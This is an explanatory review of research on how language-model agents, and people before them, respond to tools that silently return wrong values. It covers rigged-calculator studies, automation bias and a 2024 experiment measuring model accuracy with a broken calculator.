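# Silently wrong tool outputs: experiments on whether language-model agents accept them

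## What a silent tool fault is

A language-model agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that works in a loop. It calls tools such as calculators, search engines and code executors, reads the text or data they send back (tool returns), and continues until it finishes a task. A silent tool fault, or silent fault, is a tool return that is well formed and carries no error signal but has wrong content. To study these faults, researchers replace a correct return with a wrong value, called the injected value, without telling the agent, and record what it does next.

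A calculator asked for (2 + 3) × 5 should return 25. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem to illustrate three ways of corrupting the answer. Replacing a digit gives 21, inserting an extra digit gives 205, and flipping the sign gives −25.

### How an agent calls a tool and continues

The model itself cannot run a calculator. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer lists the tools and the form their inputs take, and the model chooses when to call them. If a user asks for (2 + 3) × 5, the program around the model sends it the question and a description of the calculator. The model replies with a structured request that names the calculator and gives the expression. The program runs the calculation, adds the result as a new message, and sends the model the whole conversation so far. The model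 then either makes another call or writes its final answer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one question from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a test of agents in online commerce, write the loop as three short equations. Here q is the user's query, T the set of tools, and hₜ the history at step t:

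aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The agent A picks an action aₜ, such as a call to the calculator, and the environment E answers with oₜ, the tool return. The sign ⊕ means that the program appends both to the history. The complete history at the end of the task is the agent's trajectory. In the third line, the program appends oₜ whether or not it is correct, so a wrong 21 enters the history just as a correct 25 would, and the agent picks every later action with the 21 in its history. If the user wanted the price of that many items at 10 dollars each, the agent may next ask for 21 × 10 and get the wrong price, 210, even though the calculator did this multiplication correctly.

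The model also receives the developer's description of the calculator and the result, but never the code that produced the result. If the calculator has gone wrong, the model can detect the error only from the value itself, the rest of the history, and what it can work out without the tool.

### Silent and announced faults

An announced fault comes with an error message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows developers how to pass one on to the model, using an error text, for example that a weather service is unavailable, and a field named "is_error" set to true. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a documentation page for a standard way of connecting models to tools, describes the same sort of flag. The model would receive a message like this if a calculator timed out, but if the calculator returned 21 when the answer was 25, the model would receive the wrong number as a normal result, with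 no flag.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used both announced and silent faults in one experiment. The announced faults are a timeout, a tool that disappears, and a call that fails as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. Each gives the agent an error string. With a silent fault, the call succeeds, but the experimenter has changed a number in the output by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an element from a list or replaced a field. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between transient and permanent faults. A calculator with a transient fault returns 21 once, then the correct answer, 25, when called again. With a permanent fault it returns 21 every time, so repeating the call seems to confirm the wrong answer.

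Papers use different terms for this distinction. Kraishan calls failures loud or quiet, while Zhu and colleagues call them explicit or implicit. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) had already separated signaled from unsignaled failures. Confusingly, its "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output. A calculator that wrongly returns 21 would be an unsignaled content failure in that taxonomy.

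Researchers disagree somewhat about how believable the wrong value has to be. Zhang and colleagues require a silent error to be plausible as well as free of any failure signal. −25 is a doubtful case by that standard, since (2 + 3) × 5 is clearly positive. Sun and colleagues include it anyway. In this broader usage, a fault is silent if it comes without a failure signal, even if the value is absurd.

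Outside the laboratory, silent faults have ordinary causes. Kraishan gives the example of a cache that returns an out-of-date value of the correct type, and Zhu and colleagues that of a shop's stock count that went negative because an inventory update came late. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that labels users by their interests. For a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, the tool used to return "local sports". After an update that gives the word "blockchain" too much weight, it returns "blockchain", which is also a valid label, and the agent starts basing its recommendations on it. These faults give the agent false information without any attacker being involved. They differ from indirect prompt injection, described in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which someone plants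 hidden text that the model treats as an instruction.

### When a wrong return matters, and where it comes from

Not every inaccuracy is worth catching. A robot that has to pick up an apple does not need the apple's exact coordinates. Sun and colleagues therefore define a critical error by its effect on the task. Let o be the actual return, o∗ the correct one, d(o, o∗) the distance between them, and ε (epsilon) a threshold. Let ŷ be the agent's final output and s a score for how well that output does the task. Then:

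d(o, o∗) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o∗)

This means that once the tool's return is further than ε from the correct one, the final output scores worse than it would have with the correct return. If the user wants the exact value of (2 + 3) × 5, ε is zero and any deviation lowers the score. If the user only wants to know whether the answer is above 10, returns of 21 and 205 do no harm, but a return of −25 does.

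The definition leaves open how to measure distance. If distance is the numerical difference from the right answer, 25, then 21 is 4 away, −25 is 50 away and 205 is 180 away. If it is the number of characters that must be changed, inserted or deleted, all three are one step away. The inequality also assumes that the agent builds on the tool's return in some way, because an agent that ignored the 21 and answered 25 would score no worse than before. The experiments measure whether agents do build on it.

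Sun and colleagues trace a wrong return to three sources. The tool's input may be wrong: an agent that leaves out the brackets asks for 2 + 3 × 5, and a sound calculator returns 17. The context may be incomplete, as when a robot's planning program cannot know what is inside a closed cupboard. Or the tool itself may err on good input, like an object detector that takes a tomato for an apple. They give each source its own threshold, and the return stays within ε if all three stay within theirs:

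d(i, i∗) < ε_i and d(c, c∗) < ε_c and d(t, t∗) < ε_t ⟹ d(o, o∗) < ε

where i is the input, c the context, t the tool, and the star again marks the correct version.

Their catalogue of real tool errors lists only bad inputs for calculators. A calculator that gets (2 + 3) × 5 wrong is artificial, but it is useful because it isolates the third source of error. The agent's request is correct and the problem is complete, so only the returned number is wrong.

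Sun and colleagues split the work of handling such a number into detecting the failure, deciding whether the input, the context or the tool was at fault, and planning a recovery, either by refining the input and context or by replacing the tool. An error message can settle all of this at once. An agent that reads "Missing operand" knows that something failed, that the input was to blame and what to fix, none of which it could learn from the number 21.

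### What an agent can do, and how researchers score it

Suppose the calculator has returned 21. The agent can simply use the value. It can doubt the value and use it anyway, by working out 25 in its reasoning and then reporting 21. It can check again, by repeating the call or running the same sum in a code executor. It can correct the value and answer 25. And it can warn the user that the calculator's figure looked wrong, whichever answer it gives. These responses combine in ways that a single score would blur:

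| What the agent does after the calculator returns 21 | Adopts the value | Detects the fault | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 21 without comment | yes | no | no |
| Works out 25 in its reasoning, notes the conflict, answers 21 | yes | yes | no |
| Answers 21 and warns the user that it may be wrong | yes | yes | no |
| Answers 25 without mentioning the calculator's figure | no | no | yes |
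| Answers 25 and tells the user that the calculator was wrong | no | yes | yes |
| Rejects 21, miscalculates and answers 20 | no | yes | no |

Acceptance means using a tool's wrong value as if it were right. Its most direct measure is the adoption rate. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of runs whose final answer contains the injected value, out of the runs in which a tool returned that value. This excludes runs in which the agent never called the calculator, because an agent cannot accept a value it never received.

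The override rate, also theirs, is the adoption rate on those problems that the model answers correctly without a tool. Yang and colleagues ask the model each question three times with no tool available, and count it as answerable if at least two of the answers are right. Imagine 100 arithmetic problems, of which the model can solve 80 unaided. Given a rigged calculator, it adopts the wrong value on 40 of the 100, and 28 of those 40 are problems it could have solved. The adoption rate is 40 percent and the override rate is 28 out of 80, or 35 percent. (Sun and colleagues use "override" the other way round, for a model that overrules its tool.)

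Detection means that the agent says or shows that it regards a return as a problem. Kraishan gives a second language model the call, the return and the agent's next words, and asks whether the agent treated the return as a problem. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, "Noticed", which requires the agent to identify the anomaly explicitly and take some related remedial action. An agent that questions the 21 but still reports it would pass Kraishan's test and fail theirs.

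A detection rate means little without a no-fault baseline, the same measurement taken when nothing was corrupted, because some agents complain about every return. An agent that wrote "this looks off" each time would detect every silent fault in an experiment, but its warnings wouldn't help anyone tell faulty returns from correct ones. Kraishan therefore has the same judge label runs with correct returns too, without telling it which runs those are.

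Recovery means reaching the correct outcome despite the fault, and the criteria for this also differ. For a calculation, the obvious test is the final answer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* uses tasks that change things such as files and bookings, so Kraishan compares the state the agent leaves behind with the state the same model reaches when the tools work. Two fault-free runs can also end differently, so Kraishan compares those with each other too. Recovery does not imply detection. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of question-answering agents, records separately whether the agent reaches the right answer and whether it acknowledges that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agent in the table that answers 25 without mentioning the fault has recovered, but its user continues to trust the broken calculator.

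The opposite error is false rejection, in which the agent doubts or discards a correct return, as when the calculator correctly returns 25 and the agent decides that the answer must be 20. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower version called "Tool Ignored", in which the tool is right but the model sticks to its own reasoning, so its final answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model reasons its way to 18 on a geometry problem, its code returns the correct 17, and the model answers 18. An agent that believed no tool at all would have an adoption rate of zero, but it would constantly reject correct returns.

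### Why accepting a tool's value is not in itself a mistake

Tools are meant to supply what the model lacks. Anthropic's guide recommends them for current prices, today's weather and the contents of a database, and advises against them where the model can answer from its training alone. If a weather service returns 15 degrees when the true figure is 19, an agent with no other source has no basis for rejecting the figure. Yang and colleagues likewise note that adoption, which they measure, does not by itself establish overreliance, because tools are meant to go beyond what the model learned in training.

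Deferring to a tool can be the better choice even when the agent has its own answer. Suppose a calculator is right 99 times in 100, the model's unaided arithmetic on some hard set of problems is right 80 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 problems, the calculator will be right and the model wrong about 1,980 times, and the reverse will happen about 80 times. An agent that sides with the calculator whenever the two disagree will be right in roughly 95 percent of those cases. On the rare occasion when an experimenter has rigged the calculator, the same sensible policy will lead the agent to adopt a wrong answer. On problems like (2 + 3) × 5, which the model gets right 999 times in 1,000, the calculator will be right and the model wrong only about 10 times in 10,000, and the reverse will happen about 100 times, so the agent should keep its own answer.

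This is a reason to look at the override rate alongside the adoption rate, because the override rate leaves out problems on which the model had no better answer of its own. It is still an imperfect guide to what the agent should have done. A model that gets a question right two times out of three may have no good way of telling whether its current answer is one of the right ones.

Some silent faults give the agent no evidence of an error. Zhang and colleagues list stale values, which used to be correct, among their types of silent error, but leave them out of their test. To recognise a stale value, an agent would need earlier or dated evidence to compare it with, and the agents in their test never see any.

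## People given calculators and instruments that are secretly wrong

Researchers gave people secretly faulty tools long before they tried this on language models. Around 1980, Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt wired a calculator to give wrong answers, as Craghead (1991) recounts in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*. The participants were students and adults who were good at estimating the results of calculations, and the researchers told them to check their estimates on the calculator. Even they usually accepted the wrong answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault.

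They could see that the calculator disagreed with their own independent answer, but they accepted the calculator's answer anyway. Craghead doesn't report how large the errors were or how many people objected, so it is hard to say how unreasonable this was. The size of the errors matters because someone who estimated 500 would have little reason to reject 540 but good reason to reject 5,000.

Glasgow and Reys returned to the question in 1998 with *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students*. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites it as an earlier study that used a rigged calculator to test how far numerate people defer to the machine. The three experiments in the 2019 paper are the closest human counterpart to the studies of agents.

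### Three experiments with a rigged calculator

LaCour and colleagues told university students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students answered six arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator available. In the first experiment, with 240 students, half had a calculator that added 15 percent to the answers to the third and fifth problems and rounded to a whole number. For 1,994 − 1,942 it displayed 60 instead of 52, and for 6,766 ÷ 12 it displayed 648 instead of 563.83. Typing the problem in again produced the same wrong answer. Some students saw only the arithmetic, while others saw the same numbers in a story that asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, or the price of one credit hour at their university.

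The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student typed the calculation in at least twice or entered the correct answer despite the display. They left out students who had not used the calculator on that problem, just as the adoption rate leaves out agents that never called the tool. They counted 21 percent of the students who saw 60 as suspicious, compared with 7 percent of those who saw 648. Only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator mentioned any suspicion at the end.

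The other 120 students, whose calculator worked, provide a baseline. They answered the subtraction correctly 97.5 percent of the time and the division 87 percent of the time. Almost none of them typed either problem in twice, so the rechecking in the rigged group was a reaction to the wrong values and not a general habit.

LaCour and colleagues wondered whether a 15 percent error was too subtle, so they tried larger errors on 61 more students. Only an error of 120 percent raised much suspicion. They then used errors of that size with 120 new students and added two problems on which the calculator broke a basic rule of arithmetic. It gave a negative product for two negative numbers, and a product above 3 for two numbers below 1. A third experiment repeated this with 122 students, who could win a small gift card for doing well.

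| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator displayed | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
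| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The rates range from 7 to 61 percent within a single research programme, so a single figure for how often people accept a wrong calculator's answers would be misleading. Much of the variation comes from the problem being solved. When the errors were proportionally the same size, students were much less likely to question the answer to the division than the answer to the subtraction, presumably because fewer of them could do the division in their heads.

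The prize was associated with higher scores on the study's mathematics tests, but it did not make students significantly more suspicious of the calculator. A four-second delay before each answer, meant to give students time to start working it out themselves, did not either. Students with higher numeracy, measured by how well they handled numbers on separate tests, tended to be more suspicious in all three experiments. The story format also increased suspicion, but only when the error was large. An answer of 114 is easier to recognize as wrong when it is supposed to be the age of a grandmother born in 1942. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, the larger error alone did not make students who saw bare arithmetic significantly more suspicious.

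Students who had doubted the calculator on the third problem went on using it about as often as the other students.

### What an estimate can catch

An obvious defence is to estimate the answer before looking at the calculator. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never did this. Many people also lack the skill. Craghead reports that in a US national assessment, only 24 percent of thirteen-year-olds picked the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8. Both fractions are close to 1, so the answer is about 2.

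Even with a good estimate, students can only catch calculator errors that are larger than the estimate's own error. For example, a student might estimate 6,766 ÷ 12 by working out 7,200 ÷ 12, which is 600. That is 36 above the true answer, 563.83, and 48 below the rigged calculator's answer, 648. The student would have little reason to object to 648, though 1,240 should look absurd.

Finding upper and lower limits can work better than making a single estimate. For multiplication, Craghead describes rounding both numbers down, then both up, so that the exact answer must lie between the two results. Similarly, 6,766 ÷ 12 must lie between 6,000 ÷ 12 and 7,200 ÷ 12, which are 500 and 600, so 648 is impossible. For 1,994 − 1,942, the last digit is enough to rule out 60, because 4 minus 2 is 2, but most of the students who saw 60 accepted it.

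Craghead also reports that Reys and colleagues found people estimated better when a problem had a context than when it was pure computation. That fits the grandmother result, although students didn't need to estimate in that problem, only to know how long people live.

### Flight simulators and automation bias

A calculator user has to check a result from memory or by mental arithmetic, while a pilot can often check one instrument against another. Psychologists who study cockpits use the term automation bias for errors that people make when they rely on an automated prompt instead of looking for information themselves (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*). A commission error is following a wrong prompt, and an omission error is missing an event because no prompt came.

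*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong directive for 6. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map never did.

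| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right directive (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
| Aid fails to announce the event (6 events) | 59% | 97% |
| Aid gives a wrong directive (6 events) | 35% | no comparison |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives, or 65 percent, although an instrument they knew to be perfect contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed only 3 percent of the same events. The aid still improved their overall performance because it was right so often, so a cockpit designer who looked only at total scores would keep it.

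Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each directive. Students told that they must verify every directive still followed an average of 3.31 of 6 wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told only that they could verify. The only remedy that worked was explaining beforehand what commission and omission errors are and how people come to make them. Students given that explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, but they made no fewer omission errors.

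Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire to professional pilots. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots stated on a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Aviation Today also mentions a separate experiment in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper checklists.

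### Doctors and wrong electrocardiogram readings

Machines that record electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity, often print a computer's interpretation alongside the trace. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) examined how these interpretations affect the reading of ECGs. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) reports a randomised trial with 105 doctors in training, some of whom received an ECG with a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no measurable effect on how the doctors read the trace, but 30 percent of those who received it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, against 10 percent of those who did not.

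The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But it shows that scoring only the stated answer can miss a tool's influence. These doctors would have passed a test of whether they copied the computer's reading, even though the reading influenced their treatment decisions.

Doctors also miss software errors in ordinary practice, where no experimenter has planted them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, covers 988 patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false in 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the false diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulant drugs they should not have had. These figures come from patient records, so they depend on what the doctors wrote down. About 91 percent of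 the software's diagnoses in the study were correct, which helps explain why doctors trust it.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and deferring

People may accept a wrong value because they never saw anything odd about it, or because they saw the conflict and decided that the tool was more likely to be right. In the first case they need a reason to look, and in the second they need a better idea of when to trust the tool.

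Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether people in the simulator had followed wrong directives because they failed to check the gauges or because they checked and then discounted them. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The questions stated how reliable each source was, and these figures varied. Scores could range from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, and scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges.

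This is reasonable evidence but not proof. In the scenarios, the checking was done for the students and they were told the exact reliabilities, whereas in the simulator they were busy with a joystick. In the car and power-plant scenarios, students also leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. Directives in the simulator always recommended an action, so some of the 65 percent may reflect a preference for acting, regardless of the source of the advice. The good estimators of 1980 clearly did notice and defer.

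Asking people afterwards doesn't reliably show what they noticed. LaCour and colleagues invited general feedback on a final page but never asked directly about the calculator, so a student who had doubts could easily have left them out. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there, so a pilot may sincerely but wrongly recall checking a second indicator.

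Habit explains much of this behaviour. Calculators are almost never wrong, and the rigged one got the first two problems right. Skitka's aid gave about fifteen good directives for every bad one, so a student who checked them all would usually have found no error. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* similarly argues that people cannot spend their time deciding whether to trust every tool they use, and that students in the calculator experiments lost nothing by being fooled. The small prize in the third experiment only partly answers that objection, because a chance of a five-dollar gift card gives people less reason to check than a tax return would.

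In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, although the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

### Comparing people with agents

The 21 percent of students who doubted the answer 60 cannot be compared directly with a language model's adoption rate in a later experiment, such as the broken-calculator experiment of 2024, because the two numbers measure different things. A student who typed the problem in twice and then entered 60 counts as suspicious, but an agent that did the same would count as having adopted the value. LaCour and colleagues also did not test whether each student could have solved the problem without the calculator, so an override rate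 cannot be calculated from their data.

Skitka's 65 percent is no better as a benchmark, because her students knew that the aid was fallible and had perfect gauges in front of them. An agent with a rigged calculator usually has no warning and no second instrument, only its own arithmetic. That arithmetic may be much better than a student's, and a model can check a sum by writing a few more lines of text, whereas a person needs effort and patience.

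Comparing patterns in how people and agents respond is fairer than comparing their rates. Researchers can test whether agents, like students, notice a large error more readily when the number describes something familiar, or whether a general instruction to verify helps agents as little as it helped Skitka's students. To compare rates directly, researchers would have to give people and models the same problems, with the same wrong values and warning, and score both by the final answer.

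## The broken-calculator experiment of 2024

LaCour and colleagues did not know which of their students could have solved a problem without the calculator. When Sun and colleagues tested language models, they first had each model do the arithmetic unaided to find out which problems it could solve without a calculator. They then gave the same models the output of a correct calculator and a broken one, and counted the right answers. They presented the results in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

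### The equations and the prompts

A program generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three random whole numbers and two operations drawn from addition, subtraction and multiplication. Easy equations used numbers between −20 and 20, medium ones between −100 and 100, and hard ones between −1,000 and 1,000. The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+, and Google's Gemini-1.5.

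Without a tool, each model answered in three ways: directly, after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting, "step by step" in the tables here), and with step-by-step reasoning after reading five worked examples.

In the calculator conditions, the researchers pasted a calculator's supposed output into the prompt instead of having the models call one. For (2 + 3) × 5, the model received the question, an instruction to refer to the tool output, the expression under the heading "Calculator API", and the result. The prompt ended by asking for a "Thought" and then an answer, and it contained no hint that the result might be wrong. The correct calculator gave 25, while the broken one gave 21 (a digit replaced), 205 (magnitude changed by inserting or removing digits) or −25 (the sign flipped).

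| Model | No tool, direct | No tool, step by step | No tool, step by step with examples | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.0% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 64.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 34.3% | 52.3% | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 62.0% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

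Every model scored 8 to 23 points above its best unaided score with the correct calculator, and below it with the broken one, by 6.6 points for Gemini-1.5 and 62.6 for GPT-3.5. Sun and colleagues report a loss of up to 47 percent, but that is the figure for Command-R. Kraishan, summarising the experiment two years later, writes that language models over-trust tools that fail silently, which describes GPT-3.5 and Command-R well but hardly describes Gemini-1.5.

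The size of the loss also depends on which unaided score is the baseline. GPT-4 got 64 percent right when it answered directly and 76 percent when it had a broken calculator and could write a "Thought", so on that comparison the broken calculator did no visible harm. On the same comparison, GPT-3.5 still fell from 61 to 23 percent.

These figures measure accuracy, not how often models adopted the calculator's wrong output. GPT-3.5 got 77 percent of the equations wrong with the broken calculator, but some of those errors may have been its own miscalculations. Sun and colleagues report that models usually failed by copying the wrong value and making up a justification for it. Flipped signs were the only kind of corruption that did not sharply reduce the accuracy of GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5.

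### A disclaimer, a confidence score and a checklist

Sun and colleagues then added three kinds of warning to the prompt. The first was a disclaimer that said "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. The second added a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the disclaimer. The third was a four-question checklist that asked whether the sign, the size, the last digit, and all the digits were right.

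The table gives accuracy with the broken calculator, with and without the disclaimer.

| Model | Plain prompt | Plain, disclaimer | Step by step | Step by step, disclaimer | With examples | With examples, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 46% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 29% | 42% | 11% | 23% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 60% | 84% | 71% | 82% |
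| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The two-sentence disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's score by 30 points on the plain prompt and by 35 with step-by-step reasoning. Skitka's students, by contrast, followed about as many wrong directives with "Verify" beside each one as without it. However, the disclaimer did not help Command-R on the plain prompt, and GPT-3.5 reached 87 percent with worked examples and no disclaimer.

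The more elaborate warnings were mostly no better than the disclaimer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 79 percent with the confidence score and 80 percent with the checklist. With only 300 equations, gaps of a point or two mean little. There were some large exceptions. When Command-R also had worked examples, it scored 23 percent with the disclaimer, 46 with the checklist and 53 with the confidence score. On the plain prompt, the confidence score lowered Gemini-1.5 from 90 to 76 percent, below its score with no warning.

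Both warnings also contained information that a real developer would not have. A calculator does not produce a confidence score, so Sun and colleagues computed one from the number of characters that differed between the wrong value and the right one, which required already knowing the right answer. The checklist named the kinds of corruption that the researchers had used.

The wrong values may have helped. Command-R+ got 84 percent right with a broken calculator and a disclaimer, but never more than 77 percent with no tool. This is probably because a value with a flipped sign still contains every digit of the correct answer, and one with a replaced digit contains all but one. A model that detects the error can correct such a value without redoing the whole calculation. It can't correct a wrong name from a search engine this way.

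### Accepting or rejecting the output

To answer correctly with a broken calculator, a model has to notice the error and produce the right value. Sun and colleagues separated the two skills with a second task, in which the model only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. They used the 300 wrong outputs and added 300 correct ones, so a model that rejected everything would score 50 percent.

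GPT-3.5 got 79 percent of these verdicts right on the plain prompt without a warning. This is enough to work out how many wrong values it must have rejected. Let r be the share of wrong outputs that a model rejects, k the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and a its accuracy over both halves. Then

a = (r + k) / 2, and since k cannot exceed 1, r ≥ 2a − 1

GPT-3.5 rejected at least 58 percent of the wrong values, yet it had answered only 23 percent of the equations correctly when it saw those values in the first task.

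| Model | Correct answers with the broken calculator | Correct accept-or-reject verdicts | Wrong values rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| Command-R | 16% | 62% | 24% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 92% | 84% |

One reason for the gap is that rejecting a value takes less work than correcting it. The answer to 9 × (20 + 7) must end in 3, because 9 × 7 is 63 and 9 × 20 ends in 0, so a model can reject 248 without finding 243. Another reason is that asking a model to accept or reject an output suggests that the output may be wrong, whereas telling it to refer to the output suggests that the output is right. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) draw the same distinction in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They note that Sun and colleagues showed strong models can reject a faulty output when detecting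 faults is the task, but not how often they do so unprompted.

In the second task, GPT-3.5 and Command-R mostly erred by accepting wrong values when they were given no warning. With a warning, they rejected far more values, including many correct ones. The three larger models accepted wrong values and rejected correct ones at similar rates.

Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot in the first task but often hurt in the second. GPT-3.5 with a disclaimer fell from 86 to 67 percent when it reasoned first, and Command-R+ fell from 89 to 78. Most of the errors after step-by-step reasoning were false rejections, which Sun and colleagues traced to miscopying. For example, a model that rewrites 9 × (20 + 7) as 9 × (20 + 1) will get 189 and reject the correct 243. They suspect that solving the equation and judging the output in one call is too hard for the model. They suggest having it answer first and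 compare the two values in a separate call, but did not test this.

GPT-3.5's rise from 46 to 81 percent with the disclaimer is less impressive than it seems, because every calculator output behind those two figures was wrong and a model could ignore them all without losing accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 80 percent when it reasoned step by step without a tool, so the disclaimer may just have led it to ignore the calculator. If it also ignored a correct calculator, its score would fall nearly 20 points from the 99 percent it reached with one.

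### Which errors the models rejected

Sun and colleagues examined how six features of the problem related to how often each model rejected the wrong outputs. The first two were the numerical difference between the wrong value and the right one, and the string difference, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. The next three were the kind of corruption, the size of the numbers in the equation, and the size of the correct answer. The last was the equation's difficulty for each model. They used the no-tool results to sort the equations into those the model solved directly, those it solved only with step-by-step reasoning or examples, and those it never solved.

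Numerical difference and string difference can rank the same errors in opposite orders. Turning 123 into −123 changes one character but moves the value by 246, while turning it into 119 changes two characters and moves the value by 4. Across the wrong outputs, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.49. Models rejected wrong outputs more often as string difference increased, and numerical difference predicted rejection much less well.

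This is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues suggest that models memorise strings of digits and do not really reason about arithmetic. Under their definitions, replacing a digit or flipping a sign changes a single character, so a string difference of two or more must come from inserted or removed digits. The models may have been reacting to answers that were far too long or too short, which people also notice. Numerical difference grows with the size of the answer. Changing the first digit of a seven-digit number creates an error of at least a million, but the models were bad at checking numbers that long (see the size results below). Percentage error, which LaCour and colleagues used, would have been a fairer test.

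Later work suggests that both measures matter. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance on a roughly logarithmic scale explained about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, string difference about 21 percent, and the two combined about 73 percent. Telling the models that the numbers were integers weakened the influence of string difference but did not remove it. These results make it unlikely that models treat numbers only as strings, though rating similarity is a different task from catching an error.

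The easiest kind of corruption to catch varied by model. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 were best at rejecting flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at rejecting changes of magnitude, and Command-R+ was best at rejecting a wrong last digit. Most of the models caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, as a person doing mental arithmetic would.

The rejection rate dropped sharply in all five models when the correct answer was above a million. Only the hard equations, mostly those with two multiplications, can produce answers that large. Large numbers in an equation don't necessarily make it harder. For example, (1,000 − 998) × 2 is easier than 10 × 11 × 12.

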